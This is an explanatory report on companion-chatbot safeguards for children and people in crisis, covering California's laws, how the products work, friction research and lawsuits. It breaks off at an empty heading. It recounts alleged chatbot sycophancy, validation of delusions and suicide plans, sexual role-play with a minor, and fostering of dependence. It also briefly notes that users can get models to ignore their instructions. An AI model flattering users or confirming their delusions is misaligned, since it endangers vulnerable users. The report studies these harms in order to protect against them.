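# Safeguards for companion chatbots when users are children or in a mental-health crisis

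## What companion chatbots are and what friction means

A companion chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language and can be something like a friend, partner or confidant to a person over weeks or months. Some products are made for this purpose, while others, such as ChatGPT, are general assistants that people also use for company. Users include children, people with suicidal thoughts or delusions, and people who have come to depend on the chatbot. Several families have sued the companies over deaths in which they allege a chatbot played a part. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, counts 16 US states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026.

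The laws and the companies both rely on safeguards, meaning any measures intended to reduce harm, whether or not users notice them. Many safeguards work by friction, deliberately making some use of the product slower or harder. Which products need safeguards depends first on what counts as a companion chatbot, and that definition is contested.

### The Californian definition

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural-language interface, meaning that users write or speak to it much as they would to a person. The system must give adaptive, human-like responses, which excludes a phone menu with fixed answers. It must also be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by having human-seeming features and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions.

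The law firm ZwillGen concludes that SB 243 probably covers most general-purpose models on the market, because a chatbot need only be "capable" of meeting emotional needs, not designed to meet them. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) instead counts any AI system that provides companionship for a human, whatever its designer intended. Under that definition, the same product can be a companion for one user but not for another who only uses it for help with spreadsheets. This is sensible for studying harm but awkward for a statute, since an operator (the company that makes the chatbot available) would have to know how each person uses the product before knowing whether the law applied.

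The California Legislature exempted three kinds of bot:

- bots that companies use only for customer service, business operations, productivity, internal research or technical assistance;
- video game characters that keep to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation on anything else outside the game;
- stand-alone voice-activated speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to stir an emotional response.

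Lawmakers added the exemptions for speakers and games by amendment. According to the California Legislature's September 2025 analysis of *SB 243*, the bill lost some supporters because of these exemptions and the switch from outside audits to self-reporting.

Replika is clearly a companion chatbot, since its maker markets it as a companion with its own persona and none of the exemptions fit it.

A general assistant that someone uses as a friend is harder to classify, but the text of the definition covers it. ChatGPT, for example, converses in natural language, adapts to the user, speaks in the first person and can recall earlier chats. The productivity exemption does not apply, because it protects only bots with no other use. The legislative record is slightly less clear. One California Legislature analysis of *SB 243* contrasted ChatGPT and Gemini with Replika and Character.ai, which companies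 explicitly market as companions, and an operator might cite that passage as a sign of narrower intent. But the contrast concerns marketing, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, states that general-purpose models can also be companion chatbots. It also notes that OpenAI's chief executive has advertised ChatGPT's ability to "act like a friend".

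The third case is an innkeeper in a fantasy game who sells potions and gives directions to the dungeon. That character is exempt. But if the studio runs the innkeeper on a general language model and it can discuss a player's miserable day at school, it loses the exemption, because every condition must be met, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Losing the exemption does not by itself make the innkeeper a companion chatbot. The character must still be able to meet social needs, and one that forgets the player after each visit may not qualify. It is also unclear whether an instruction to stay on topic satisfies the word "cannot" in the exemption, since users can often get a model to ignore its instructions.

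### The objection that the definition is too broad

Businesses complained about the breadth of this definition before the governor signed SB 243. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* gives the example of a hotel whose concierge chatbot is so likeable that guests keep talking to it and perhaps book a longer stay. The hotel intends it as a sales tool, but the law may regulate it as a companion. In 2026 the California Broadband & Video Association, a cable industry group, raised the same complaint against AB 1988, which borrows the definition. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the association wanted a definition modelled on New York's. The proposed definition would cover a product only if its maker designed, marketed or optimised it to simulate a sustained relationship, and if the product also retained information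 from earlier sessions, asked unprompted questions about emotions, and sustained a dialogue on personal matters. SB 243 mentions neither stored history nor unsolicited prompts, which is why the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* calls it slightly broader than New York's law.

Some evidence supports the industry's side. JCOTS cites a study of simulated adolescent mental-health emergencies in which general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and companion products only 22.2% of the time. If companion products are that much worse, a law might reasonably start with them. But most people who seek companionship or emotional support from AI seem to use other products. The same report cites a British survey in which 78% of teenagers named ChatGPT as their preferred companion, and research by the UK's AI Security Institute in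 which only 5% of people who sought emotional support from AI used a product marketed for companionship. A narrow definition would therefore miss most of the conversations, even though it would cover the worst-performing products. An operator could also avoid the definition by dropping a single feature, such as the unprompted questions.

The burden of a broad definition depends on the duties attached to it. SB 243's central duty applies when a user expresses suicidal ideation (thoughts of being dead or of killing oneself), which users will rarely do with a hotel's concierge bot. The hotel must still maintain a protocol for that event, and a person injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. That is a real burden for a small firm, but it seems a better argument for lighter duties on low-risk bots than for a definition that leaves out ChatGPT.

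### The two Californian laws

California's governor signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Olshan's law firm note *Looking ahead to 2026*, 2025). It applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. Operators must keep and publish a protocol against suicide and self-harm content, including a referral (a recommendation to contact a person or service outside the chat). They must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from 1 July 2027. Adam's Law (text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026) followed on 10 September 2026. It keeps SB 243's definition and adds duties toward users under 18. It exempts colleges that offer a chatbot only for educational settings and employers that offer one only to staff, and most of its duties apply only to operators that admit children. Those duties begin on 1 July 2027.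 The first independent audits are due by 1 January 2029, although operators with under $500 million in annual revenue need none before 2032. Adam's Law seems to leave a gap, because it deletes SB 243's duties toward users known to be minors without postponing the deletion. If it takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Californian statutes usually do, the old duties will lapse six months before the new ones start.

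### How the products work

Each product runs on a large language model, a program that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train the model, a neural network, to predict the next token in passages from an enormous body of text. When a prediction is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the network's connections, repeating this until the output resembles human writing.

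A model in this state has no settled character. The operator gives it one with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the software places before the user's messages and normally keeps hidden. A few lines are enough to create a persona, such as a cheerful flatmate called Sam who loves old films and worries about the user's sleep. Some products let users write the description themselves. In slides on AI companions, Robb, a researcher at the children's media charity Common Sense Media, describes how Nomi's users create several companions with custom backstories and put them into group chats with one another.

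The model also retains nothing from one conversation to the next unless the operator adds persistent memory, the use of earlier conversations in later ones. Typically the software stores past chats, or notes on them, and inserts the relevant pieces into the prompt when the user returns, so Sam can ask how the exam went. Robb says long-term memory creates the illusion of a relationship that deepens over time. Adam's Law excludes from its definition of persistent memory any information that an operator needs to keep a child safe, so the operator could keep using a record that a child spoke of self-harm last week even with memory switched off.

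Notifications let the product start the conversation. A message on the phone's lock screen, written in the persona's voice, brings back a user who had put the phone away.

The last ingredient is training on human approval. After the first stage of training, people compare or rate the model's replies, and the developer tunes the model toward the replies they prefer. This makes models much more helpful, but it also rewards flattery, since people tend to like replies that agree with them. The resulting tendency to agree with and flatter users at the expense of truth or the users' interests is called sycophancy. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarises a study by Stanford computer scientists, published in *Science* in March 2026, which found that AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour by the user 49% more often than human answers did. A single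 sycophantic exchange made participants less willing to take responsibility in a personal conflict and surer that they were right. People also trusted sycophantic systems more and wanted to use them again, so an operator that measures success by return visits has little commercial reason to remove sycophancy.

An over-agreeable reply does limited damage to most people, and JCOTS notes that the same warmth can let users reflect on themselves without fear of judgement. The greater worry is agreeableness combined with memory. For example, if a user comes to believe that the neighbours are watching them, the chatbot may agree, store the belief, and agree again in the next day's chat.

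### How many young people use them

Estimates of companion use among American teenagers run from about one in eight to nearly three in four, mostly because the surveys asked different things. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 and found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% did so a few times a month or more. The survey counted ChatGPT or Claude when teenagers used them as companions, and left out homework helpers. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey from autumn 2025 that asked about particular purposes. It found that 12% had got emotional support or advice from a chatbot, 16% had used one for casual conversation, and 54% had used one for schoolwork.

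Common Sense Media's more recent survey, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), included younger children. It questioned 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 and found that 67% had used a chatbot, including 58% of those aged 9 to 12. Of the children who used any AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, or roughly a third of the whole sample. The share was 45% among those who felt lonely at least sometimes and 31% among the rest. This suggests that children who confide in a chatbot are lonelier than its average user, and an operator should plan for that, although the survey cannot show whether loneliness leads to AI use or the reverse.

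*Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, October 2026) reported that 77% of teenagers had used AI in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly. Only 11% of the teenage users said they enjoyed it a lot, so heavy use does not necessarily mean attachment. More than a third of 9-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, although the most popular ones require users to be at least 13. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) found that 10% of adults use AI for emotional support and 4% for companionship.

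### What friction is

Friction, which is easily confused with other safeguards, is a deliberate step, delay or limit that makes some use of a product slower or harder. For example, if a user has been talking to a companion chatbot for three hours, late at night, in growing distress, the software might suspend replies for ten minutes or require the user to answer a question before continuing. The user can still get what they wanted, but it takes more time or effort.

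With a refusal, the model declines a request because of its content, such as a request for sexual role-play, but the rest of the conversation continues without delay. A ban closes the product to a person or a group, such as everyone under 18, and waiting does not restore access. A warning, such as small print under the text box, gives information that the user can ignore without any extra effort. An invisible safeguard, such as training that makes a model less likely to endorse a delusion, changes what the product does without the user noticing.

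The lines between friction, warnings and bans are not sharp. A warning becomes friction once the user has to dismiss it to continue. A pause that lasts until a staff member reads the conversation is friction if it takes ten minutes, but hard to distinguish from a ban if it takes a week.

Frictions differ in what they change:

- **Information.** A notice interrupts the chat to remind the user that the companion is a machine.
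- **Time.** The software delays a reply or ends a session after an hour.
- **Access.** A feature such as persistent memory stays off until someone takes a step to enable it.
- **Who else is involved.** A parent has to approve a setting, or a moderator has to review a chat before it resumes.

One measure can do several of these at once. For example, the pause that AB 1988 proposes changes both the timing of the conversation and how many people know about it.

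### When friction helps

Chen and Schmidt (2024), in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction*, argue that friction, which designers usually treat as a defect, can do good. They sort good friction along two axes. One runs from inhibiting an action to stimulating one, and the other runs from serving a goal the person already has to opening up possibilities the person had not considered. They use the phrase "saving me from myself" for friction that inhibits an action to serve a goal, such as a waiting period before a purchase. Friction can also inhibit an action to widen attention, as when a dialogue box interrupts a habit by asking whether the user really wants to quit. Friction that stimulates action can push someone toward a goal, as a commitment contract does, or open up new possibilities, as when a slow supermarket checkout lane gives shoppers a chance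 to chat.

Most frictions in companion chatbots belong under "saving me from myself", where Chen and Schmidt assume a person with clear goals and a motivation to change, whose calmer self would welcome the restraint. An adult who sets a bedtime limit fits that description. A suicidal user may not, and a 12-year-old whose parent set the limit probably does not, so restraining them needs a justification other than their own plans. Chen and Schmidt use their model to sort examples and do not test whether any of them works. One example, ChatGPT's line advising users to check its answers, does not slow users down and is better described as a warning.

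Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, did run a test, of frictions built into each exchange with a chatbot. Twenty-four adults wrote short paragraphs with an ordinary chatbot, with no chatbot, and with six versions that got in the way:

| What the friction did | The two designs |
|---|---|
| Demanded a contribution | A prompt of at least 20 words, with a reply about half as long; or a draft answer from the user before the model replied |
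| Restricted access | A reply visible only while the user held down four keys; or only for 15 seconds at a time |
| Reshaped the reply | One sentence per turn; or nothing but questions |

All six versions increased workload and time on task, and made people feel that the writing was more their own. On average, each took longer than writing without a chatbot. The benefits for memory were less consistent. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants' recall of their own text averaged 0.38 with the ordinary chatbot and about 0.78 with the version that only asked questions. The version that required a draft first brought no significant gain.

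Chen and Gero call friction productive when it redirects effort or attention toward the task, the user's own reasoning or the content of the reply. Otherwise it merely obstructs. For example, one participant described the 15-second window as leaving them occupied with "how to deal with this sudden loss of info" instead of with ideas, and another thought its only use was to frustrate. The same design could also help one person and hinder another. Someone still forming a view welcomed questions, but they irritated someone who wanted evidence for a view already formed. Some participants cheated to meet the word minimum, one by typing strings of repeated letters and another by pasting in the model's earlier output.

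The participants were adults doing a writing exercise of about an hour, none of them in a crisis, and Chen and Gero did not want to discourage chatbot use in general. They rejected designs with long delays because a lockout could feel punitive, but acknowledged that delays may suit products meant to help people disengage. Some safeguards for companion chatbots are meant to do this. The study therefore cannot show whether a pause during a crisis protects anyone, but it does give designers a reason to check whether the pause directs the user to something useful, such as a call to a counsellor, or leaves them trying to get back into a locked conversation.

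## Which situations are foreseeable and call for protection

An operator has to build safeguards before they are needed, so it must decide which situations to prepare for. Lawyers and safety engineers both base that decision on what is "foreseeable", but they mean different things by the word.

### What "foreseeable" means

In law, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected harm of that kind, even without knowing who would suffer it or when. Courts usually apply the standard afterwards, when they decide who must pay. Adam's Law also applies it beforehand. It defines a "child safety risk" as a reasonably foreseeable risk of a "covered harm" to a child. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must assess such risks and take reasonable measures against the ones it finds. In the statute's text, as GovBuddy reproduces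 it, a covered harm is any of the following, if a child's use of the chatbot causes it:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm;
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child";
- a highly offensive intrusion on legally protected privacy rights;
- unlawful discrimination.

The words "reasonable child" could leave unusually vulnerable children without protection from psychological harm. Suppose a 15-year-old in the early stages of psychosis comes to believe that a chatbot is sending coded orders. An ordinary 15-year-old would have dismissed the same replies, so an operator could argue that the law does not cover the psychological harm. The clause on physical harm has no such limit. If the teenager acts on the orders and gets hurt, the only question is whether the operator could reasonably have foreseen the injury. According to a legislative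 analysis of the bill, an earlier draft would have made operators assess children's known vulnerabilities, the likelihood of harm and the differences between age groups. The final text does not list those factors.

Legislators also changed the causal link. The earlier version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed covered harms "proximately caused" by a chatbot, meaning the connection had to be close enough to justify liability. The final version requires only that the child's use "caused" the harm, although a judge may well still apply the stricter requirement. Business groups had objected to the definition of harm during the debate. *CalChamber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026) called defining harm one of the most important and difficult tasks ahead.

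Safety engineers use "foreseeable" without implying blame. Before release, they list the ways the product could hurt someone, including through uses that the maker never intended but that people predictably fall into, and estimate how likely and how serious each harm is. The expected number of harms also depends on how many people use the product. If a chatbot has 100 million weekly users and one in a million suffers a serious harm each week, engineers should plan for about 100 such cases a week, even if each would look like a fluke on its own.

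The word "foreseeable" can also cover too much. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) would have kept a companion chatbot away from children if it was "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or violence, or of sexually explicit interactions. Users can get a language model to say almost anything, so a strict reading might have excluded nearly every product. The governor vetoed the bill. Adam's Law calls for operators to reduce foreseeable risks instead of banning chatbots based on what they are foreseeably capable of doing.

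### What the lawsuits have put on record

Lawsuits bear on foreseeability even before a court decides them, because any operator can learn from them what can go wrong. They are much weaker evidence of what actually happened, since an allegation is one side's account and a settlement ends a dispute without deciding whether that account is true. Only a judge or jury can settle the facts, by weighing the evidence and making a finding. None of the five best-known cases has produced a finding that a chatbot caused a death.

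Sewell Setzer died by suicide in 2024, aged 14. His mother says in *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025) that she was the first person in the United States to sue an AI company for wrongful death over a suicide. She alleged that a Character.AI persona modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character had sexualised conversations with him and encouraged him to take his own life (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. The judge accepted that the app could count as a product under product liability law (Law360, *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, 2025). On negligence, the court asked whether the defendants had created a foreseeable "zone of risk" and could control that risk, according to the legal blog AI Laws. A judge at this stage assumes that the allegations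 are true, so the ruling established only that the case was worth hearing. Character.AI and Google settled in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings.

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, had also confided in a Character.AI persona before her suicide, according to her family. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025) covered the family's suit, one of a group filed in September 2025. ABC 17 News reported that the defendants settled Setzer's case along with four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. The Peralta suit was apparently one of the four.

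Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents' law firm, Edelson (2026), calls their case the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the parents allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. On the day they sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve. The case is pending. Early in 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated it with about a dozen others so one court can handle their shared evidence and legal questions.

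**Stein-Erik Soelberg** killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The suit over her death is part of the coordinated group, while his estate is suing in federal court over his suicide. The estate alleges that ChatGPT drew him into a world of conspiracies in which he was the central figure, a warrior with a divine purpose (Courthouse News). OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss or halt that case in favour of the state proceedings, and the judge refused in April 2026 (Daily Journal (2026)). The ruling concerned which court should hear the dispute and did not address what ChatGPT did.

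Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in October 2025. His father alleges that Google's Gemini drew him into escalating delusions and sent him on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's airport (O'Brien (2026)). Google asked the court to dismiss the case in May 2026, arguing that the complaint purports to attack the chatbot's design but really attacks its output, which raises questions of free speech (MLex, *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide*, 2026). Much of the litigation may depend on that distinction. In the Character.AI case, the Florida judge had treated the app as a product only so far as the claims concerned defects in the app, not ideas expressed in it. A missing age check is plainly a design issue, but a sentence that endorses a delusion is harder to classify because it is speech that a design decision made more likely.

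Adults feature heavily in these cases, although the public debate focuses on children. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a motion describing eight of the coordinated suits. Five of the eight are over the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48.

State governments have also sued, with a different kind of claim. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the main charge is deception. The states allege that OpenAI told the public, and especially parents, that its products were safe when they were not, and they cite its age ratings of 12+ and 13+ as part of the deception. They also allege that it collected children's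 data without proper consent. A deception claim depends on what a company promised and what it knew, so the states may not need to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general also warned OpenAI, Google, Character.AI, Replika and others directly about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", in a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites. After that letter, an operator could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen the problem.

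### A test for built-in protection

A foreseeable situation calls for built-in protection when the possible harm is severe and the person at risk either has too little time to get ordinary help or is poorly placed to protect themselves. Foreseeability alone is too broad a test, because users will also predictably get bad recipes from a chatbot, lose sleep over it and grieve when the company retires a favourite persona. If the chatbot adds to the danger in a situation that calls for protection, the operator should change what the chatbot does as well as offering help.

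*Severity* covers death, serious injury, sexual exploitation and a lasting loss of touch with reality. Lesser harms do not justify reading people's conversations for signs of trouble or interrupting them.

*Speed* matters because most protection is slow. A friend may take weeks to notice a problem, and a doctor may have no appointment until next month. If the harm could happen tonight, the chatbot may be the only thing able to respond in time.

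Whether a safeguard is paternalistic depends on whether the person at risk can protect themselves. A competent adult can close the app, so an operator should mostly leave that adult alone. A 12-year-old or someone in a manic episode may not be able to do that. The person at risk may also be someone other than the user, such as an ex-partner who doesn't know the conversation is happening.

*Contribution*, the extent to which the product makes a user's situation worse, determines how much the operator owes. It is fair to ask more of a company when its product adds to the harm. The company can also do more about that harm, because it can retrain a model to stop agreeing with the user but can't fix other causes, such as trouble in the user's marriage.

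An operator seems to owe its users a modest duty, such as giving them a crisis line's number, even if its chatbot adds nothing to the danger. American law generally does not require a passer-by to rescue a stranger, but an operator is not much like a passer-by. It invites confidences, may store them, earns money from them, and is sometimes the only party besides the user that has them. These reasons do not seem strong enough to justify calling the police whenever a user sounds unhappy.

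The rule has no separate test for likelihood, because an event must already be somewhat likely to count as foreseeable, and because even a rare event will happen many times among millions of users. Likelihood matters later, when an operator chooses how intrusive a protection should be, since a measure aimed at something rare will mostly interrupt people who were never in danger.

A widow who talks every evening to a persona modelled on her late husband is a hard case. The harm is neither severe nor fast, and she can judge for herself whether the conversations help, so under the rule the operator should not intervene, even though her friends may find them morbid. If she or the persona begins to talk about her joining him in death, her situation calls for protection, even though the product and her routine are the same.

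### Suicidal thoughts, plans and self-harm

Suicidal ideation may be only a passive wish not to wake up. Planning adds a means, a time or some preparation. Clinicians ask whether someone has a plan because most people who think about suicide never attempt it, and a plan suggests that someone might. A plan also leaves less time to intervene and gives a helper something specific to do, which is to keep the person away from the means. Acute crises often pass, so a delay can save a life. However, some people attempt suicide on impulse, without a plan, and a chatbot that waited for a plan before responding would miss them.

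A chatbot can worsen a suicidal crisis at each stage. It can agree that the user's life is hopeless, or present itself as the only one who understands, so that the user tells nobody else. It can supply information that turns suicidal thoughts into a plan, or help with a goodbye letter as if it were any other writing task. Plaintiffs in the coordinated cases allege that ChatGPT endorsed suicidal ideation and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

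A suicidal crisis meets every part of the test. Death is irreversible and may be hours away, despair makes alternatives harder to see, and a chatbot that readily agrees with the user can deepen that despair. Suicidal thoughts alone justify a referral and a change in how the chatbot talks, but planning justifies a firmer response because there may not be another conversation.

Self-harm needs separate treatment from suicide, although Californian law names them together. Many people who injure themselves do not want to die and are trying to manage unbearable feelings. If a chatbot treats every disclosure of self-harm as a sign of imminent suicide, the user may stop disclosing it. Self-harm still calls for protection, because the injuries can be serious and people who self-harm are at higher risk of suicide later, but the response should usually be less urgent. A chatbot adds to the danger when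 it presents self-injury as a sensible way of coping or suggests how to hide it from a parent.

### Delusion and mania

A person with a delusion holds a false belief with great conviction, and evidence does little to shift it. In conversation with a chatbot the belief may simply look like an interesting premise. Dohnány and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, explain how the two parties can strengthen each other's statements. Their title borrows the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share. The loop works roughly as follows:

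1. The user voices a suspicion, for example that the neighbours are watching.
2. The model, which tends to be agreeable, treats the suspicion as plausible.
3. The user takes this as confirmation from an independent source and returns with a stronger version.
4. The model bases each reply on the conversation so far. That conversation now contains the stronger claim and the model's own agreement, so further agreement becomes more likely.

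Dohnány and colleagues argue that some mental illnesses make people more susceptible because they change how people update their beliefs and make it harder to test those beliefs against reality. Isolation makes this worse by removing friends who would have questioned a false belief, for example by saying that the neighbours are just parking their car.

A chatbot's agreement can badly mislead even a careful reasoner. Suppose a man thinks there is a 1% chance that the neighbours are watching him, and he treats the chatbot as an independent source whose every agreement doubles the odds. Ten agreements multiply the odds by 1,024, from 99 to 1 against to about 10 to 1 in favour, and he is now 91% sure. But if the chatbot would have agreed whatever he said, its agreement was not evidence, and he should still think the chance is 1%.

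The loop is a theory, and there is still fairly little evidence that it occurs in patients. The Assembly Committee's analysis reports that practitioners have seen cases where a chatbot appeared to worsen a patient's delusions. eWEEK's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions* mentions a March 2026 review in *The Lancet Psychiatry*, which concluded that chatbots may validate or amplify delusional beliefs, particularly in people already vulnerable to psychosis.

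Someone in a manic episode has racing thoughts, grand plans and little need for sleep. Friends get tired, object or go to bed, but a chatbot is available all night and may praise the plans. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reports on a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking and behaviour before he tried to kill himself.

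Both conditions call for protection chiefly because they make it harder for people to protect themselves. People cannot be expected to recognise their own delusions, and they may work a reminder that the chatbot is only software into the delusion. In the Gavalas case, Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* quotes Google's reply that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. The complaint, as summarised in AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*, alleges that his account set off 38 flags for sensitive queries and that nobody intervened. If both accounts are true, the product detected the danger and made the referrals, but the delusional exchanges continued anyway.

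The law is weakest on delusions. SB 243 requires a referral only when a user talks of suicide or self-harm, which may happen late in a delusion or never. Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to stop chatbots from claiming sentience to a child or flattering one excessively. Both requirements should help, but the law has no specific rule against confirming a delusion. Its protections for children would not have covered Soelberg or Gavalas, who were adults.

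### Eating disorders and substance use

A user may ask how to eat less, how to keep a parent from noticing weight loss, or whether two drugs are safe together. A chatbot can do harm by being helpful with such requests. A request for a very low-calorie meal plan looks like any other request for a diet, and a companion that praises each skipped meal can reinforce an eating disorder. In 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew its support chatbot, Tessa, after users reported that it was giving them dieting advice. Tessa was not a companion chatbot, but the episode shows that even a chatbot made for people with eating disorders can give them harmful advice.

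An eating disorder can kill but usually does its damage over months, while an overdose can kill within hours. An operator can therefore respond to disordered eating mainly by changing what the model encourages and by suggesting treatment, but a user who has just taken a dangerous combination of drugs needs emergency help. Adam's Law requires operators to take reasonable measures to keep a chatbot from encouraging a child toward narcotics, alcohol or disordered eating. It does not stop the chatbot from answering honestly when a teenager asks why mixing alcohol and pills is dangerous, and refusing to answer could lead to a death.

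### Sexual role-play with a child, and disclosures of abuse

When a chatbot plays a lover to a 13-year-old, the chatbot itself is the source of the danger. The child may have started the game and may enjoy it, but children cannot consent to sexual activity with adults, and it is hard to see why a company's software should have more latitude. The operator therefore has to prevent the behaviour rather than respond with a referral. Adam's Law requires reasonable measures against obscene matter and also against "expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child". The second rule covers much more than pornography, but it still allows a chatbot to explain consent to a teenager or help one write a love scene for an English class.

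When a child discloses abuse, the danger lies outside the conversation, but the chatbot can add to it, for instance by doubting the child, promising to keep the secret or advising a confrontation with the abuser. A bland answer can also waste a rare opportunity to help, because the child may not try again. None of the five cases centers on such a disclosure, so the argument for protection rests on the severity of abuse and on how little a child can do alone. The abuser may also be the parent whose account is linked to the child's, a risk that Adam's Law partly anticipates. When a child seems about to attempt suicide or self-harm, the law requires the operator to notify the linked parent only if doing so would not risk serious harm to the child, and it lets the operator connect the child to a helpline instead. It also makes clear that chatbots may give children age-appropriate information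 about abuse, neglect and bullying.

### Dependence and isolation

Dependence is the least clear-cut situation on the list. Many people use a chatbot for hours without depending on it. Users show signs of dependence when they have tried and failed to cut down, become distressed when the service is unavailable, or drop friends to make time for it. The chatbot can encourage dependence by sounding hurt when users leave or by claiming to understand them as no one else does. The eight states allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitated human emotion to build dependency. The Assembly Committee's analysis is critical of the products but also quotes research in which companion chatbots often complement human relationships instead of replacing them.

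The harm from dependence is slow and varies in severity. For a competent adult, the test supports honest design, such as not guilt-tripping a user who says goodnight, but little compulsion. The case is stronger for children, who are still learning how friendships work and have less control over their habits. Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from discouraging a child from taking breaks or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. Dependence also makes every other situation here more dangerous, because a user who has stopped seeing people has nobody left to notice a plan or contradict a delusion.

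### Threats to other people

A user may tell a chatbot that they intend to hurt an ex-partner, a parent or people at a school, and the chatbot may help with the plan or confirm the grievance behind it. Most angry talk does not lead to violence, and crime writers need to write violent characters. But this situation calls for a safeguard because the harm could be severe and a real target cannot take precautions against a conversation they know nothing about.

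The best-documented example is a suit by a woman whose former boyfriend allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her while it fed his delusions about her. According to eWEEK, she alleges that OpenAI deactivated his account in August 2025 after an automated flag, then restored it after a human review. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a further hearing in May. The emergency order did not address OpenAI's liability. If her account is right, a human reviewer dismissed a valid automated warning, so human review can introduce mistakes as well as correct them. Other plaintiffs make a similar complaint about the shootings at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, a case in which OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police.

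### The dispute over causation

The strongest reason to doubt that chatbots cause distress is that distressed people seek them out. A chatbot is cheap, available at all hours and unlikely to react with shock, so lonely and suicidal people will be overrepresented among its heaviest users even if it does them no harm. Common Sense Media's finding about lonelier children may have the same explanation.

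About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If 10 million people with that average risk used a chatbot regularly, about 1,400 of them would die by suicide every year even if the chatbot had no effect. Some would leave behind painful conversations with it, and their families would wonder whether it had contributed. A few dozen lawsuits therefore cannot show that chatbots have raised the suicide rate. The lawsuits also leave out people whom a chatbot persuaded to call a friend, because those people have no reason to sue.

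This is a serious objection to any claim about the overall effect of chatbots and to policies that assume use is harmful in itself. Bans and daily time limits need better evidence than a correlation between heavy use and misery.

If distressed people seek chatbots out, crises are bound to occur in these conversations, which makes them more foreseeable. An operator can justify detecting crises and referring users to help on that ground alone, even if its chatbot has never made anyone's distress worse.

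The objection also does not invalidate evidence about how chatbots behave. A transcript shows whether a chatbot endorsed a suicide plan, regardless of why the user turned to it. Experiments can also separate the effect of a reply from the kind of person who seeks it. The *Science* study of sycophancy did this for flattering replies about personal conflicts. Self-selection does not account for its result, though the result falls far short of showing that flattery can sustain a psychosis.

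In an individual case, a court will ask whether the product was a substantial factor in that death, not whether chatbots increase suicide in general. Someone's earlier illness does not automatically excuse a company that made it worse, just as a pedestrian's frailty does not excuse the driver who hit them. The families still have to show that the chatbot made a difference. Full transcripts will matter more than any survey, and they may include replies that a complaint leaves out.

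## Recognising a crisis in a conversation

An operator has to identify a suicidal user among millions of people asking about things like homework and recipes before it can respond. It can use keyword lists, trained classifiers, larger models that read whole conversations, and human reviewers. OpenAI's content policy, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, includes versions of all four.

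### From keyword lists to human reviewers

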